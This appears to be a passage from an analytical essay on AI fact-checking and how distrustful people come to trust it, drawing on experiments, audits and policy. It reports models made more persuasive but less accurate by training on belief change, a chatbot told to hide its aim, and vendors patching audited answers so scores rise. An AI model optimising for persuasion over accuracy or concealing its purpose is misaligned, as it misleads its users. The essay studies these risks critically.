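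Having several competing chatbots helps to some extent. Suzgun and colleagues found that different models drew on quite different sources for the same events, and Grok and Perplexity sometimes contradicted each other on X. But some causes of error affect all of them. In a working paper cited by NPR, the researcher Morgan Wack found that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Several products are then likely to fail on the same claim. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found that multiple models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims, before and after it had written about them.

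Errors can also be concentrated in one population. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, the models were 79% accurate in Hindi and 89–91% accurate in the other languages. When they answered Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. An American estimate of a chatbot's benefits may therefore be too high for India.

### Whether distrustful people will use the tools

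The calculation covers only people who see a verdict. Researchers show verdicts to participants in experiments, but elsewhere people can ignore a fact-checker or never install it.

In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) tested NewsGuard's extension in people's own browsers. The extension put a green shield beside links to reliable news sites and a red one beside links to unreliable ones. In mid-2020, the researchers gave a random group of Americans an incentive to install it. About 95% did, and 80% still had it in the last week of the study. The researchers surveyed 3,337 people before and after, and had browsing records for 968.

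The labels had no detectable average effect on the quality of the news people read, their belief in widespread false claims or their trust in the media. The study was large enough to rule out all but very small effects. Labels could hardly improve what most people read, because more than 65% had visited no unreliable news site in the weeks before the study.

The tenth of participants with the worst news diets did seem to benefit. The average reliability score of what they read rose by 5.4% during the study and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free version ended. Aslett and colleagues had not planned this analysis and call the result suggestive. If it is right, the people who most need such a tool can learn from it. But they had an incentive to install it, and presumably few would have looked for it otherwise. The labels also rated whole news sites, so an AI that checks individual claims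 might do better or worse.

In *The Demand for Fact-Checking*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2021) tested whether people want their news fact-checked. They offered Americans who had voted for Joe Biden a weekly newsletter of stories about Biden's economic rescue plan, and told some of them that the researchers would fact-check every story and flag any errors. When the stories came from MSNBC, this raised sign-ups by 0.3 percentage points from 55.6%, which was not statistically significant. Yet people did expect the fact-checked newsletter to be more accurate. Among participants who passed an attention check, fact-checking lowered demand by 6.2 points for those who were very liberal and raised it by 4.5 points for everyone else.

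The researchers explain this with a simple model. A reader thinks the plan is good with probability *q*, and thinks that a friendly outlet would praise it with probability *p* even if it were bad. Fact-checking changes what the newsletter is worth to that reader by

(α − β) × (1 − *q*) × *p*

Here α is the value of acting on accurate information and β is the pleasure of reading something that confirms one's view. The check matters only when the plan is bad and the outlet would have praised it anyway. The reader then gains accurate information but loses a story that confirms their view, so a reader with β greater than α would rather not have the check.

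When the outlet is on the other side, a fact-check removes errors the reader finds unpleasant, so both motives give the reader a reason to want it. If α and β are both 1, *q* is 80% and *p* is 50%, checking a friendly outlet is worth nothing to the reader and checking a hostile one is worth 0.8. The experiment fits this prediction. When the stories came from Fox News, the promise of fact-checking raised sign-ups by 7.9 percentage points, from 44.5%.

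Distrust doesn't explain this reluctance, since more than 90% of participants had at least some confidence in the researchers' ability to check MSNBC. People who also doubt the checker may be even more reluctant. We don't know whether Republicans would respond the same way, but the results suggest that strong partisans on either side could welcome an AI that checks their opponents' news and avoid using it on their own.

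Many people don't open a fact-check even when it is one click away. In one version of DeVerna and colleagues' 2024 experiment, participants could press a button to see each of ChatGPT's 40 judgments. About half opened an average of 37, and the rest opened seven or eight.

For people who do ask a chatbot, we should compare it with what they would have used otherwise. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, estimated that up to 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots for political information before the 2024 general election. They then assigned 1,147 people to investigate political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount, though chatbot users took 6–10% less time. If people are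 mostly switching from search engines, the effect on public knowledge could be close to zero.

People who avoid chatbots still see AI judgments in the summaries above search results, which most American adults say they read. NPR found that these summaries debunked falsehoods less often than chatbots did, and failed more often than the ordinary search results below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, but Microsoft Bing's did not. People who distrust AI may therefore see it mainly in one of its less reliable forms.

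### What a system learns when belief is the reward

A company could try to win over sceptics by training its model to say whatever makes people believe it. The large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which LLMs argued for positions on 707 political issues, show the risk. The researchers used an LLM to judge the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, and checked a sample of its judgments against those of professional fact-checkers.

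In one method, researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With open-source models, this raised the average persuasive effect by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, from a baseline of 7.3. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

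Simply telling a model to use facts and evidence had a larger effect on accuracy, and lowered it. With that instruction, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average system in the study made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A reader would therefore see about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, among far more claims than anyone is likely to check.

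The falsehoods themselves don't seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of claims a model made predicted its persuasiveness much better, and models apparently make more mistakes when they make more claims. A company could therefore, in principle, train a model to be both persuasive and accurate, but it would have to reward accuracy separately. If it measured only whether people changed their minds, it would not notice a loss of accuracy.

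However, when Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive or to support whatever users already believed, people who researched topics with it learned as much as those who used the normal version. But the researchers changed only the model's instructions and did not train it on people's reactions. Their participants were also looking for information, which may have kept the conversations closer to the facts. In any case, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models changed political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did.

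X's Community Writer, which includes a version of Grok trained on ratings, already learns from approval. Its way of choosing drafts resembles Hackenburg and colleagues' method of picking the best of 12 replies. The important difference is bridging, under which a note that flatters one side should fail. But bridging offers less protection against mistakes that appeal to both sides, such as sounding more certain than the sources.

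This selection can make notes more or less accurate, depending on the raters. Suppose an AI writes 100 drafts, 90 of them accurate, and raters approve 60% of the accurate ones. If they approve 30% of the inaccurate ones, about 95% of the displayed notes will be accurate. If inaccurate notes are more appealing and raters approve 70% of them, that share will fall to about 89%. X could check this by having outside checkers judge a random sample of displayed, rejected and discarded notes, without telling them which were which. It could then compare the Grok version trained on ratings with the other one. If the trained version's notes won more approval but were no more accurate, the training would only have made them more appealing to raters.

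### Government orders and company tests

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* explains that the order limits federal purchases to LLMs that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The order describes ideological bias broadly, including concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts and to get enough information from vendors to judge whether a model complies.

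The order applies to what the government buys, but companies may not want to maintain a separate model for one customer. They therefore have a commercial reason to show that their products are neutral. OpenAI has tested ChatGPT for political bias with about 500 prompts. Anthropic tests a model by giving it paired requests from opposite sides of an issue and comparing how well it handles each.

Brookings criticises both companies for not making clear how they developed their tests, whether anyone could game them and whether outsiders have audited them. Anthropic has released the materials for its paired test, so others can at least rerun that one. Brookings also found no industry-wide bias test, so a company can choose one that suits its product.

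A model can be even-handed and still be inaccurate. Suppose users submit 100 claims from each party, and 40 of the first party's claims are false but only 20 of the second's. A perfect fact-checker would call twice as many of the first party's claims false. If a customer insisted on equal rates, say 30 for each, the fact-checker would have to approve ten false claims from the first party and reject ten true ones from the second. Its accuracy would fall from 100% to 90%, and all its errors would help the first party. The order doesn't require equal rates, but a vendor that fears a complaint may move towards them.

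Comparing the model's error rates on each side's claims would be better. That requires someone both sides trust to settle which claims are true. A government certificate may not be enough. Endorsements of COVID-19 vaccines by Trump and Biden put off many of their opponents, and a certificate from either administration could have a similar effect.

Owners can also change a model's answers without a government order. According to Brookings, Grok's answer to a user in July 2025 was that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and in the next day's version the answer was low birth rates. The question was one of values, but an owner could change factual verdicts just as quickly, and a reader who had learned to trust the old version might not notice.

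### Separate referees for each side

Some companies offer AI systems made for one political side. Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, including Arya, from the conservative social network Gab, and Truth Search, from Trump's Truth Social. Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question, but it changed its answers to 42.5% of them when the researchers asked again. Truth Search cited a few mostly conservative outlets but still scored left of centre on both quizzes, probably because it runs on Perplexity's technology.

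Truth Search, which put a conservative brand on a mainstream model, often cited sources that had little to do with the question, so those citations were not a good reason to trust it. Such branding might seem a good way to reach sceptics, since verdicts unwelcome to conservatives would count as statements against the brand's interest.

Two chatbots with opposite political leanings could be useful if people consulted both, because a judgment they shared would be hard to blame on bias. But in He and colleagues' second experiment, most liberals and most conservatives chose the chatbot that matched their own politics. In ordinary use, each side might consult only its own chatbot and see any disagreement between the two as proof that the other one is biased.

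Asmolov expects the same problem between countries. Governments increasingly want AI models under their own control, and Russia has begun drafting a ban on Western LLMs. Fact-checkers that use these national models could produce incompatible versions of events, each with official backing. Asmolov suggests that AI systems should present competing interpretations and the assumptions behind them instead of ruling on what is true. A government would find it harder to use such a system for propaganda.

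This could work well for the parts of a dispute that depend on values, where people on both sides liked balanced answers. Asmolov also says that accepting several interpretations does not make all claims equally valid. But a chatbot still has to decide which interpretations to include, and that is a judgment about truth. If it included too many, it would have the same problem as the climate chatbot in Dubey's studies, which presented denial alongside mainstream science.

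### Proposals for earning trust

Researchers concerned with AI's long-term effects have proposed ways to make its judgments deserve trust. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues argue that society should hold AI systems to a higher standard of truthfulness than people. They propose that institutions evaluate systems before release and judge disputed statements afterwards, but warn that political interests could capture those institutions and use them for censorship. Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas: Epistemics* (2024) suggests asking different groups what evidence would convince them that an AI is trustworthy, then building systems that can provide it. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, have sketched tools that would show the track record of whoever is making a claim.

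There are good theoretical reasons to think a public track record makes an AI system more credible, but little experimental evidence. A high accuracy figure had only a modest effect in the experiment by Amaddio and colleagues, and nobody has tested a long record that covers each side's claims separately. The accuracy figure also depends heavily on the choice of questions. Depending on the test, leading chatbots in early 2026 could be described as 95% accurate or as repeating falsehoods more than a quarter of the time. A useful record would cover a random sample of what users ask, include true claims as well as false ones, and restart when the company changes the model.

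Outside audits could produce such records. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a series of reports from its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark. But an audit by fact-checkers may not impress people who distrust fact-checkers, which is one reason for opposed institutions to run audits together. Auditors also need to keep some of their questions secret. After NPR shared its results, Google said it had updated some of the answers, and Bing stopped showing AI summaries for the failed searches NPR had sent to Microsoft. These changes may have helped a few users, but they would also raise the companies' scores on a repeat of the test without making the systems more reliable in general.

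Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose a standard for influence on opinions, where no answer key exists. They compare changes in people's views after talking with an LLM to changes in deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans talked with one of six LLMs about policy proposals. The proposals that gained support tended to be those that had gained support in the polls. Unlike the polls, however, the LLMs did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls, since an LLM could reach the same result by worse means. Their standard could help detect a model that pushes opinion in an odd direction, but it can't show whether a factual verdict is correct.

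Open methods let outsiders look for problems a company would rather not publicise. X made much of the research on Community Notes possible by releasing notes, ratings and code. Few sceptics will read this material, so they would benefit mainly through critics they already trust. Openness can also reduce credibility, as it did when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed that a chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim. People had good reason to discount that chatbot, but nobody has tested whether readers would also react badly to honest instructions.

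Some people would object to this research because companies that learn what makes sceptics accept a verdict can use the same methods for wrong verdicts. They would say companies should concentrate on being right and let credibility follow. The evidence supports much of this objection. Irrelevant citations slightly raised trust in ChatGPT's answers, a higher invented accuracy figure made a correction more convincing than a lower one did, and persuasive explanations made people accept more mistakes.

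But people may not notice when an AI is right. Musk rejected a correct answer from his own company's chatbot, and people who never consult an AI can't learn that it has improved. When deciding how to present a verdict, a developer can ask whether each feature would still win trust if the AI became less accurate. A friendly tone or a familiar brand probably would, but a regularly updated count of the AI's errors against each side would not, as long as somebody else did the counting. Credibility based on such a record takes longer to build, and in the meantime a company may lose distrustful users to a rival that tells them what they want to hear.
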